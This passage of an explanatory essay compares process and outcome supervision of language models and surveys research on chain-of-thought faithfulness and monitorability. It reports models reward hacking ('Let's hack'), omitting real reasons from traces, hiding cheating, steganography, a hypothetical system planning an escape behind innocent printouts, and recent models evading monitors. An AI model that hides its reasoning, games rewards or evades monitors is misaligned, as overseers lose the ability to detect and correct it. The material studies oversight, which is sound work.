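But the expert is often a computer program that searches or plans before it acts, and the developers can record what it computes along the way. Procedure cloning trains the agent to predict those intermediate results first and the action last:

procedure cloning loss = −log P(action, given the steps and the situation) − sum of log P(each step, given the earlier steps and the situation)

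This is the next-token loss again, with recorded computations in place of words.

In one experiment, the expert solved mazes by breadth-first search. The search spreads out from the agent's position one ring of squares at a time until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back to find the best first move. Yang and colleagues saved a snapshot of the map each time the search expanded. The procedure-cloning agent learned to produce each snapshot from the previous one and to choose its move from the final snapshot.

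This agent reached the goal every time on mazes it had never seen. A behavioural-cloning agent had a success rate close to 100% on its training mazes but 0% on new, larger ones. Another agent learned to predict the search results as a side task, without using them to choose its move, which helped in the smaller mazes but not in the larger ones. The steps seem to have helped most when the agent had to use them to choose its move.

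The gains were smaller on other tasks. In a simulation where two robot arms sweep particles into bowls, procedure cloning reached 83.9% of a perfect score, compared with 78.2% for the previous best method. The recorded procedure in that task was only the coordinates of the expert's target. For a set of small video games, Yang and colleagues recorded only the planned moves and the goal image from the end of a much longer search, and the agent still handled changed conditions better than the alternatives did.

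These experts were all programs, so their computations could be recorded exactly. People leave no comparable record. *Thought Cloning* (2023) proposes training agents on recordings of people who think out loud as they act, but its experiments used synthetic thoughts in a simple simulated world. Its agents did better than agents trained on actions alone, even when the action-only agents had room for hidden computation of their own. Procedure cloning also takes more computation to run, since the agent has to generate the steps, and developers may need trial and error to find a good way to write them down.

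Specialists classify the method differently. CeSIA's textbook calls it "procedural cloning" and lists it as a kind of process oversight. *Process Imitation*, from appliedAI, treats it as a complement to process supervision and uses that term only for rewarding steps, as Lightman and colleagues did.

Next-token training also resembles the proposals for safer training in that the model's score for predicting a sentence doesn't depend on what happens after the sentence appears. If the training text includes an email to a supplier, the model gets the same credit for predicting it whether or not the supplier lowered the price. MONA's myopic optimisation also prevents later outcomes from affecting the score. But the people who wrote the text did care about results, and a model that predicts a manipulative email well has learned something about how to write one.

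### Why the loss doesn't settle it

Ought classifies next-token training as outcome supervision. Its list of ways to supervise outcomes starts with adjusting a neural network's weights to reduce its training loss. In next-token training, the outcome is a good prediction, and training will favour any internal calculation that produces one.

Yet Ought's process-based systems can also use imitation. One of its examples is a system that advises on business decisions. The process-based version imitates actions that looked good in advance to a human supervisor who had evaluated them thoroughly with AI tools. The outcome-based version learns whichever decisions turned out to be profitable. Both versions reduce a training loss, but for Ought they differ in how people chose what the system learns.

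Uesato and colleagues used nearly the same loss for process-based training on worked solutions and for outcome-based training on the model's own solutions that reached the right answer. Even their process reward model learned by predicting a token, "correct" or "incorrect", after each step.

To identify which kind of supervision a system received, we need to know where the target tokens came from as well as the training formula. People wrote the worked solutions, the model's own solutions were selected using an answer key, and the reward model's labels came from human judgements.

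Reinforcement learning in general raises the same difficulty. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) describes it as guessing and checking, followed by next-token training on the guesses, weighted according to the reward. A signal therefore reaches every token even when the reward depends only on the final answer. If that were enough to count as process supervision, outcome supervision would be a kind of process supervision.

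Defenders of the broad reading can repair it by also requiring that each position have its own signal rather than a copy of the judgment of the whole output. Next-token training on existing text meets this condition, but GRPO with an answer key and ordinary whole-response feedback don't.

### The targets record what someone wrote

Even with that repair, next-token training is an unusual form of supervision. Its targets reflect patterns in the text and, as Raschka points out in *Next token prediction*, don't directly label factual correctness, helpfulness or instruction following.

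The flawed solution begins 3 × 12 = 35. A fairly good model might give 35 a probability of only 0.02 after the equals sign. Its loss at that position is 3.91, compared with 1.03 for the other four tokens combined. The largest correction in the line is therefore at the one token where the model was right and the text was wrong, and it pushes the model towards the mistake. A model usually learns the correct product anyway, but this is because most texts containing this multiplication give the right answer, not because the loss measures correctness.

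The same applies to whether people show their working. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small models to multiply 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. Some training examples gave the answer straight away. The rest gave the running product after each number, so every step was easy. When 75% of the examples showed the working, the models soon learned to show it too and got every answer right. When only 25% did, a model that always picked its most probable next token answered straight away and did no better than chance, even after more than 12 million examples.

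Both models had learned the long method, but the second had also learned, correctly, that most people skip the working. If the program sampled tokens from the model's probabilities, the second model showed its working about 25% of the time and was right whenever it did. It guessed the other 75% of the time and was right in half of those cases, for a total accuracy of about 62.5%.

The tipping point is at one third. Let *p* be the share of examples with working. These always begin by repeating the first number, and half of the short answers also begin with it by chance. After a matching first token, the text therefore continues in proportion to *p* and stops in proportion to (1 − *p*)/2. Continuing is more likely only if *p* is above 1/3.

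Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy with 25% worked examples rose to 100% within a few rounds, because the long answers were right more often and so earned more reward. Next-token training had taught the model two processes but left it more likely to use the worse one, and outcome supervision taught it to use the better one.

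Developers can add the missing judgement by checking the text before they train on it, though nobody does this for tens of trillions of tokens of web text. If a mathematics teacher checks a set of worked solutions and removes every one with a mistake, then a competent person has approved each step that remains as a target. Fine-tuning on these solutions has much of what the narrow form requires, and it may be the most sensible reading of how Uesato and colleagues use the term.

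The teacher in this example has never seen a step the model produced. During training, the model always continues the reference text. If it would have written 35 where the text has 36, training corrects that prediction and then supplies 36 as the input for the next one. The model gets no practice at noticing that it has written 35 or at recovering from it, which is one reason errors can grow when a model later continues its own text. A labeller in the studies by Uesato and colleagues or Lightman and colleagues would have seen the model's 35.

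### Fitting every token without learning the plan

Feeding the model the reference text has another effect, which Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated with a puzzle. Several separate paths of numbered nodes lead out from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, along with the numbers of the central node and a goal node at the end of one path. It has to write the path from the centre to the goal. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, since only one link leads into each node along the way.

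During training, however, the model predicts each node after being shown the correct path up to that point. Once it has the first node after the centre, it can predict the rest without planning or using the goal, by finding the previous node in the list and copying the node it links to. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

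Only the choice of the first node requires the model to work out which path leads to the goal. The training text supplies a target for that choice, but the easy tokens no longer teach the model anything that helps with it. To choose correctly, the model has to trace the whole path back from the goal before writing anything, and it gets only one right-or-wrong signal for that entire hidden calculation. A token-level target at this position therefore works very much like outcome supervision.

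Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 such puzzles and tested them on new ones of exactly the same shape. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, got entirely right:

| Paths from the centre | Nodes in each path | Random choice of path | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | Correct path hidden during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
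| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |

With ordinary training, the model fitted its training puzzles perfectly but chose a path at random on new ones. Mamba, which has a different architecture, and a smaller model trained from scratch failed in the same way. To check the explanation, the researchers supplied a random first node. The models nearly always followed the path from that node to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

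The last two columns show two ways around the problem. When the training text gave the path from the goal back to the centre, every token was easy to predict for the right reason, and the model learned the task. In the other version, meaningless placeholders replaced the correct path in the model's input, so the model had to predict all the nodes from the map alone. That removed the cheat but made the task much harder. GPT-2 Large couldn't learn it for paths of 20 nodes, and the smaller models failed at almost everything.

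Training on reversed paths with the same loss worked because the text contained the reasoning in a usable order, so the experiment doesn't show that next-token training is bad at teaching reasoning. A current model that writes out its reasoning could trace the path backwards before answering. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

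Next-token training might not teach a model how a writer planned a work of fiction. A novelist may decide early that a traitor is really a double agent but reveal it only near the end. A model trained to predict the book from left to right can learn to predict the revelation from the clues before it, without learning that the writer had to plan it before writing the betrayal.

The puzzle gives reason to doubt that training supervises a model's reasoning just because every token has a target. The models received a correct target at every position and still learned a procedure that nobody would have approved. A person watching a model choose its first node could have asked why it chose that one.

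### A teacher that grades the student's own tokens

On-policy distillation has features of both forms. Ordinary distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on text written by a stronger one, the teacher. In the on-policy version, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares this to having a chess coach grade each of your moves, and ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner never reaches.

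The teacher doesn't write any comments. A program runs it over the student's text and records the probability it would have given to each token. The penalty for a token is:

penalty = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

Suppose the student writes 3 × 12 = 35. The student gave 35 a probability of 0.30, while the teacher gives it 0.001. The penalty is 5.7, and training makes 35 less likely at that point. The two models agree on the equals sign, so the penalty there is close to zero.

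A good teacher would probably also give a low probability to the 30 in the next line, 35 − 6 = 30, because the answer should be 29, but not to the 6 in 30 ÷ 5 = 6, which is correct. The grades would then mark both mistakes as wrong without penalizing the correct division. Neither of the rules for human step labels does this.

This works only because the teacher takes the student's earlier text as given. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student must work out how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. It treats the question as an arithmetic problem and gets it wrong, since the ice would have melted. The heaviest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer receives no penalty because it follows from what the student had already written. An answer check would have penalized the final answer and not the phrases that led to it.

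Each penalty also affects only the token it belongs to. The developers set the weight on future tokens to zero, much as MONA excludes later rewards, and found that raising it did not improve results.

On-policy distillation can take far less computation than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab reports that in the development of Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models, reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in about 1,800. In the lab's own direct comparison, distillation matched a model trained by reinforcement learning with 50 to 100 times less computation. But the teacher in that comparison was the model that reinforcement learning had produced, so the student didn't have to search for a good strategy that training on outcome rewards had already found.

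Thinking Machines Lab likens its method to process reward models and presents the savings as a sign of what "process supervision and dense rewards" could do. This uses "process supervision" in the broad sense. The comparison is fair insofar as the feedback is on the student's own work and differs from token to token.

A teacher's probability for a token measures how likely the teacher would be to write it, so an unusual but correct step can get a heavy penalty, while a mistake that the teacher and student both tend to make gets none. Thinking Machines Lab calls the penalty "unhackable" in the limited sense that a student can do well only by behaving as the teacher would. If the teacher has learned to cheat on tests, a student that does well under this penalty will learn to cheat too. A person can see from the penalties where the two models disagree, but not why.

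By 2026 the method was common. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using it, and Instella-MoE's last training stage also used it. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a commentary on Fu and colleagues' research, describes the token-level signal as surprisingly brittle on long outputs. A plausible reason is that the student's text drifts away from what the teacher would have written, so the teacher's probabilities become less informative where the student most needs correcting.

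A higher-scoring teacher isn't always a better one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that on-policy distillation works only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student hasn't already seen in training. For a student from the same model family, a teacher with 7 billion parameters was indistinguishable from one with 1.5 billion. So detailed feedback on every token can contain very little new information, which is hard to tell from the number of signals alone.

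### What each reading is useful for

The broad reading, if it also requires each position to have its own signal, suits questions about how efficiently a model learns. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that the information in an outcome reward stays about the same however long the answer is, while the information in token-level feedback grows with the number of tokens. This is a good reason to group next-token training, distillation and step labels together when discussing training efficiency.

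The broad reading is misleading for questions about oversight. Under it, a company that trained a model on a million reasoning traces no employee had opened could truthfully say it used process supervision. Anyone who hears that claim in a safety argument will assume that someone, or at least some trusted system, checked the steps. The narrow reading requires such a check, so on-policy distillation would need more than a list of probabilities to qualify.

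The clearest example of the narrow form is auditing how a system breaks a task into subtasks. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes describes a version in which the system prints out each subtask before doing it. People pick printouts at random, carefully judge how much they like each one compared with the alternatives, and use the results to train the system. This covers far fewer units than next-token training, but each judgement is about whether the step makes sense.

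The table compares these methods on what gets judged, what the judge can see, and what can be corrected and when. "Broad" here includes the condition that each part has its own signal.

| Method | What gets its own signal | What the judge can see | What can be corrected, and when | Which form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | each token of an existing text | no judge is needed; a person may have checked the text beforehand | the model's predictions, during training; mistakes in the text remain as targets | broad |
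| Whole-response feedback | the complete answer | the answer and any working it includes | the model, after the answer is finished | neither |
| On-policy distillation | each token the student writes | a teacher model processes the student's text so far | the student, in training | broad |
| Step labels | each line the model writes | the written lines, but not the computation behind them | the model, in later training; the solution itself if someone checks it line by line as the model writes | broad, and narrow if the judge can follow the steps |
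| Audited decomposition | each printed subtask that people select | the subtask and, if the audit includes it, the result | the model, in later training; the current task only if the audit comes before the next subtask | narrow |

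## Whether the overseer can see the reasoning that matters

Step labels and checked decompositions both depend on the assumption that the steps show a reader how the system reached its result. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes explains why this assumption seemed wrong from the start. His example is a system that prints its subtasks for auditing as it looks for a way to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensor some cars use to measure distances.

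Nobody sees the thinking that produces each printout, even though the process looks completely open because the printout describes what the system is about to do. The system could first plan an escape onto the internet and then print whatever message suits that plan. Byrnes thought that calling this arrangement "process-based" was almost a shell game. Developers can hope that the printouts describe the only process that matters, but nothing in the arrangement guarantees it.

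This objection seriously weakens Ought's case for task decomposition, which depends on people being able to tell what the system is doing. If Byrnes is right, splitting a task replaces one large unexplained outcome with many small ones, which is still an improvement when the steps are small. Byrnes is open to the argument that a language model can't do enough thinking between one token and the next to devise and carry out a dangerous plan. An hour of thinking with a large scratchpad is more worrying, and Byrnes can't say where between the two the danger begins. Byrnes also doubts that a system restricted to very small amounts of hidden thinking could do much useful work.

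The same objection doesn't apply to Karnofsky's version, which doesn't depend on anyone being able to read the system's reasoning. Its safeguard is that training ignores what an action later causes, and that holds however the system arrived at its proposal. Readable reasoning would still be useful, but only the narrow form requires it.

The objection also applies to step labels, since a labeller sees only the written step. How much that matters depends on how closely a model's written reasoning matches the way it reaches its answers, which researchers have studied.

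### What written reasoning has to do

CeSIA gives three conditions for relying on a model's written reasoning, which it credits to a 2022 proposal by Tamera Lanham:

- The reasoning has to cause the answer. A model might recognise the pens problem from its training data, settle on 6 at once, and then write out working that leads there.
- It has to be complete. The working might be sound but omit that the model found 6 in an answer file.
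- It has to be straightforward, with no hidden messages. A model could in principle store information in its punctuation or choice of words, where a human reader wouldn't notice it. This is called steganography.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the answer. A trace can contain reasoning that caused the answer and still leave out part of that process. In the second example, the model might really have worked through the sums and used the answer file only to check them. The working would then have caused the answer, but it would not have been the whole process.

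An overseer also has to notice a problem that appears in the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives a sequence of five conditions for monitoring reasoning traces, including that the monitor catches the harm. A monitor that is too weak will fail even when the trace is perfectly honest. When several conditions fail at once, the framework directs developers to the earliest, because that is where monitoring first failed.

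Even a trace that meets every condition shows only what the model thought about. CeSIA compares this to how people drive species to extinction, usually without planning to. They clear a forest or put up buildings without considering the animals that live there, and a record of their thoughts would contain nothing to object to. If an AI system never considers a harmful side effect of its plan, the overseer has to think of it unaided. Approving proposed actions has the same weakness, since the overseer must also foresee the harm.

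### Tampering with the reasoning

Nobody can simply compare a model's written reasoning with its real reasoning, because nobody has a readable record of the latter. Researchers can change the writing, however, and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways:

| Change to the reasoning | What it tests |
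|---|---|
| Cut it off after each sentence and ask for the answer | whether the model had already settled on its answer |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue from there | whether the model uses what it has written |
| Have another model reword it | whether the exact wording carries hidden information |
| Replace it with rows of dots | whether the model only benefits from the extra computation that a longer text allows |

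In one question, the model had to work out what share of a population has at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. It correctly multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%. The model continued from the false figure, got 6%, and chose 4.67% from the options, which didn't include 6%. In this case, the written reasoning clearly affected the answer.

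Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampling the model's reasoning 100 times for each question. The table gives their scores for how much the answers depended on the reasoning. A score of 0 would mean the tampering never changed an answer.

| Questions | Dependence, reasoning cut short | Dependence, mistake inserted | % right without reasoning | % right with reasoning |
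|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic, from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| Completing a text | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| School science, harder set | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| School science, easier set | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

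On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On the three science sets, it did so less than 10% of the time, so an overseer who read those explanations would mostly have been reading text that made no difference to the answer. The reasoning mattered most on questions that the model usually got wrong without it. On the logic questions, the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other set except algebra, even though the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point.

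The other two tests were reassuring. Rows of dots didn't improve the model's accuracy, and rewording the reasoning barely reduced it. For this model, then, the benefit came from the content of the reasoning.

The most important result for oversight is that larger models tended to rely less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion one did. Lanham and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave models of different sizes addition problems. Every model also relied less on its written working when the problems were easier, presumably because it had less need of written steps to solve them.

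Lanham and colleagues caution that each test rules out only one way for reasoning to be unfaithful, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model might have noticed the inserted mistake and corrected it in the next sentence, as a good reasoner should. The traces averaged about four sentences and came from a model trained on human preferences. Today's reasoning models learn to write much longer traces through reinforcement learning.

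The same methods produced some evidence for task decomposition. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that answers depended most on the written reasoning when models split a question into subquestions and answered each one separately. This supports Reppert and colleagues' idea of making the answer depend on written text. It also partly answers Byrnes, because the system actually uses the text that connects the subtasks, even though the thinking inside each subtask remains hidden.

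### Reasons that the trace leaves out

Cutting or rewording a trace can show whether it affects the answer, but not whether it is complete. Another test gives the model an improper reason to choose an answer and checks whether the trace mentions it. Lanham and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues that put biased examples in the prompt. The models followed the bias, but their explanations gave other reasons and never mentioned it.

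That study used ordinary models that wrote out their reasoning when asked. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic studied the same question in models trained to reason, and the title of their 2025 paper states their conclusion: *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. So developers who want to supervise reasoning traces can't assume that reinforcement learning on hard problems makes them complete.

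*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every omitted hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. It takes traces that failed a hint test and replaces each one with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace counts as faithful on this measure, because the model needed it. The paper argues that a trace can be faithful on this measure without mentioning the hint.

The two tests measure different conditions, so both sides can be right. A trace may help to produce an answer and still leave out one of the reasons for it. Which failure is worse depends on what the overseer is looking for. An overseer checking a mathematical argument can accept a trace that omits where the idea came from if the argument is sound, but one checking whether an agent cheated needs that information.

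### Why a model might have to think aloud

A trace doesn't need to be a full record to help catch bad behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, starts from this premise. It recommends chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's trace and flags anything suspicious so that someone can block the action or investigate. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

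Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why traces may reveal what an overseer needs to know. Models tend to write their reasoning down even when they don't have to, though this tendency could disappear. The stronger reason is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it back. A calculation with too many successive steps for one pass through the layers therefore has to go through the trace, which serves as working memory. People can normally understand the trace because the model learned language from human text.

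This argument implies that overseers have a good chance of seeing the plan if the most dangerous actions require long planning. Korbak and colleagues point out several gaps. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with important work. The trace of a hard task may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. A model might also give words meanings that nobody else can decode. Some researchers are developing models that reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, and these models would not need to write out their reasoning.

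They also complain that existing faithfulness tests don't distinguish what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write, and that most of them use simple questions. A model that leaves a hint out of a short answer may not have needed any written reasoning, so the omission is weak evidence about whether it could hide a plan that took it thousands of words to work out.

### Should developers reward the trace?

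When OpenAI announced its work on step labels in 2023, it presented readable reasoning as one of the benefits. It said that rewarding each step would encourage a model to follow a process people approve of, whereas outcome supervision might reward a bad process that is harder to inspect. By 2025, some of the people who had worked on the project, including Bowen Baker, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, were worried that such rewards would make reasoning less trustworthy. Baker was a senior author of the joint statement, and Sutskever and Schulman endorsed it.

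Korbak and colleagues argue that when developers reward only results, the trace affects the reward only by helping the model reach a good answer, so the model gains nothing by making the trace look respectable. The trace may then contain things that training would punish in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Models that exploit a flaw in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their traces. If developers also reward the trace for looking good, training discourages such content there too, and the overseer loses evidence of what the model intends.

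The main research behind this concern is *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues cite it for the point that reading a model's reasoning traces could catch more misbehaviour than watching its actions alone, and for the risk that training on those traces makes them a less faithful guide to the model's decisions.

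The 2023 and 2025 positions conflict less if we consider what a reward on the trace would discourage. A false line such as 3 × 12 = 35 usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model trained on both steps and answers does best by getting the multiplication right. A plan to cheat, however, often improves the measured result. If an overseer penalises the model for writing about cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without saying so, and only the second keeps the extra reward. Labelling mathematical steps for correctness therefore seems much safer than penalising suspicious thoughts, though a model that already has the answer could still learn to add working that graders like. The 2023 experiments couldn't settle the question, because Lightman and colleagues never trained a generator on step rewards.

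The joint statement also doesn't call for a ban. Korbak and colleagues think it's plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of process supervision could make models much better aligned. If one did so but slightly reduced monitorability, they say developers might reasonably accept that tradeoff. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

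Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't protect it completely either. The same parameters usually produce both the trace and the answer, so training a model to write agreeable answers may make its traces more agreeable too. Raters who see the trace may let it influence their scores for the answer. Even using a monitor to find and fix flawed training tasks could make traces less useful for catching cheating over several rounds, because the cheating that survives will be the kind the monitor missed. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing traces to users because, although more people could spot problems, companies would be under pressure to make the traces look safe.

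*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies faulty rewards as another cause of less informative reasoning traces. A developer who follows the advice not to grade traces could still cause this problem by rewarding the wrong results.

Developers have also graded traces by accident. In some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, the models that scored each attempt had access to the trace as well as the answer. OpenAI investigated and found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to keep traces out of the grading. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and mentions that Anthropic has made the same mistake. These incidents suggest that limited accidental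 grading does no obvious harm, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if a developer deliberately graded traces throughout training.

The advice against rewarding traces applies differently to each view of process supervision. Step labels directly conflict with it because they reward the trace. Decomposition is somewhat better protected, because other parts of the system have to use each subtask's output, and an output that merely looks good may not work. Karnofsky's version can follow the advice almost completely, because the overseer can leave the thinking unread or let a monitor read it without affecting the reward. Some pressure on the thinking remains, because an update based on the proposal also changes the thinking that led to it.

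### How readable traces were by late 2026

For a while, the evidence on monitoring was encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that monitoring reasoning traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their traces showed, even when told to. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but models got worse with more training after pretraining and with more time to think. This seemed to be good news, because a model that can't control its trace on request would probably struggle to disguise it for its own purposes.

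By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looked at models' ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning and their ability to control what their written reasoning contains. Either ability could make traces less useful.

Models became better at reasoning without writing it down as their base models became better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace, which complicates the hopeful finding from March. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

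The link with text prediction is more troubling because developers work to improve text prediction in every new model. A rule against rewarding traces can't prevent a loss of transparency that comes from pretraining. Lanham and colleagues' results would also lead us to expect this loss, because their larger models needed written reasoning less.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, came to a similar conclusion in December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this matters because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended and so rely on monitors to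 stop harmful actions in time.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested before it could only solve problems of up to about 6 minutes this way. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, but the increase is large. For such problems, a model can now do much of the work that a person would need to write down, and no overseer can read it.

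The institute also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to. They still have trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words, and the institute has no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did, so monitoring actions isn't an easy substitute for reading a model's reasoning.

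Developers report the same trend for their own models. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI reports in its documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The commentary predicts that within a year trace monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job. The institute is less pessimistic and still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

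These findings weaken the case for relying on traces, and they also change the risks and benefits of rewarding them. In 2025, a developer who trained on the trace risked spoiling a valuable source of information. As models do more of their reasoning outside the trace, there is less of that information to protect, but training on the trace also has less potential benefit because it can't correct reasoning that never appears there. Decomposition has one advantage, which is that a developer can force information to pass between subtasks as written text. But a model that can do 40 minutes of a student's work without writing out its reasoning can still do a lot of unseen reasoning within a single subtask.

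### Capable, faithful and readable

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, argues that this difficulty goes deeper than any training method. Developers want a system that is better than people at its task, a transcript that records how it really reached its answer, and a transcript that people can understand. Gwern's claim is that they can have only two of these:

- A capable system with a faithful transcript will use ideas that people can't follow in full.
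- A faithful transcript that people can follow will come from a system with the same limited concepts and mistakes as its readers.
- A capable system with a readable transcript will give an explanation that is shallow, misleading or wrong, like the simplified stories adults tell children.

The main example is a chess endgame table, a database that gives the right move for every position with only a few pieces left. No short set of principles could cover so many positions. Someone may explain a move by saying the rook needs to get into play, but that doesn't determine the move, and the full reason is an enormous calculation. Gwern also describes how programs like AlphaGo agreed with human experts more often as they improved, then less often once they had surpassed the experts. Human supervision might likewise make an AI system's reasoning more human up to about human level, and less human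 beyond that.

The endgame table is an extreme case, because it contains almost nothing except separate facts. Other work can be very hard to produce but still possible to check. For example, a mathematician may be able to follow every line of a proof that only its author could have found. Gwern's argument is strongest for judgements that combine a vast number of small considerations, as in Go or perhaps the design of a complicated machine. People also have the most trouble dividing these tasks into steps.

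Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, replied that people can choose the last two for now. They will eventually want systems that surpass them, but much work, including much AI safety research, doesn't require such systems. A safe system at about human level, with reasoning that is both faithful and readable, might be a good improvement on today's situation. AI companies would have to choose not to build more capable systems that they knew how to build, or be forbidden to. Roger called that situation scary, but not impossible.

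## Whether mistakes are caught before later steps build on them

An overseer who finds a faulty step can stop or replace it before later steps depend on it, or train the model to make that mistake less often.

Next-token training, answer checks, whole-response feedback and on-policy distillation correct only the model, rather than the response it is writing. Step labels can help correct either, since a process reward model can reject a bad line as the model writes. Task decomposition makes it easiest to correct the work, because a checker can inspect each output before the next subtask uses it. Reppert and colleagues used this ability to inspect intermediate outputs to repair their system between runs.

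Karnofsky's version can stop a bad action if it is audited, but most actions aren't. The only protection against bad unaudited actions is what the model learned from earlier audits. Any scheme that checks only a sample of steps has the same limit. The sample may be enough to train the model to behave better, but correcting the mistakes in its work requires checking every step that matters.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

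If each step is right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a single mistake spoils the task, an n-step task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

Now add a check that catches a share c of mistakes and never rejects a good step. The model redoes each rejected step until one passes. An attempt is right with probability p, and it is wrong but passes anyway with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). In every other case the model tries again, so the chance that the step which finally passes is right is:

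q = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If p is 0.99 and c is 0.9, q is 0.99 / 0.991, or about 0.999. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Better training can achieve the same without any check, if it cuts mistakes from one step in 100 to one in 1,000:

| Chance that 100 steps all succeed | No check | Check that catches 90% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One mistake per 100 steps | 37% | 90% |
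| One mistake per 1,000 steps | 90% | 99% |

In the table, the model makes fewer mistakes in the lower rows, and a check catches its mistakes before later steps build on them in the columns to the right. Either improvement lets the model take on tasks about ten times as long at the same risk of failure. With one mistake per 100 steps and the check in place, a 1,000-step task succeeds 36% of the time.

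These figures assume that errors are independent, that a second attempt is as good as the first, and that the check is equally likely to catch every mistake. With real errors, the success rate can be higher or lower than the formula gives. If a model misreads one task in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, its average accuracy per step is 99%, and it succeeds on 99% of tasks. If every 100-step task contains one step that the model always gets wrong, its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it fails every task.

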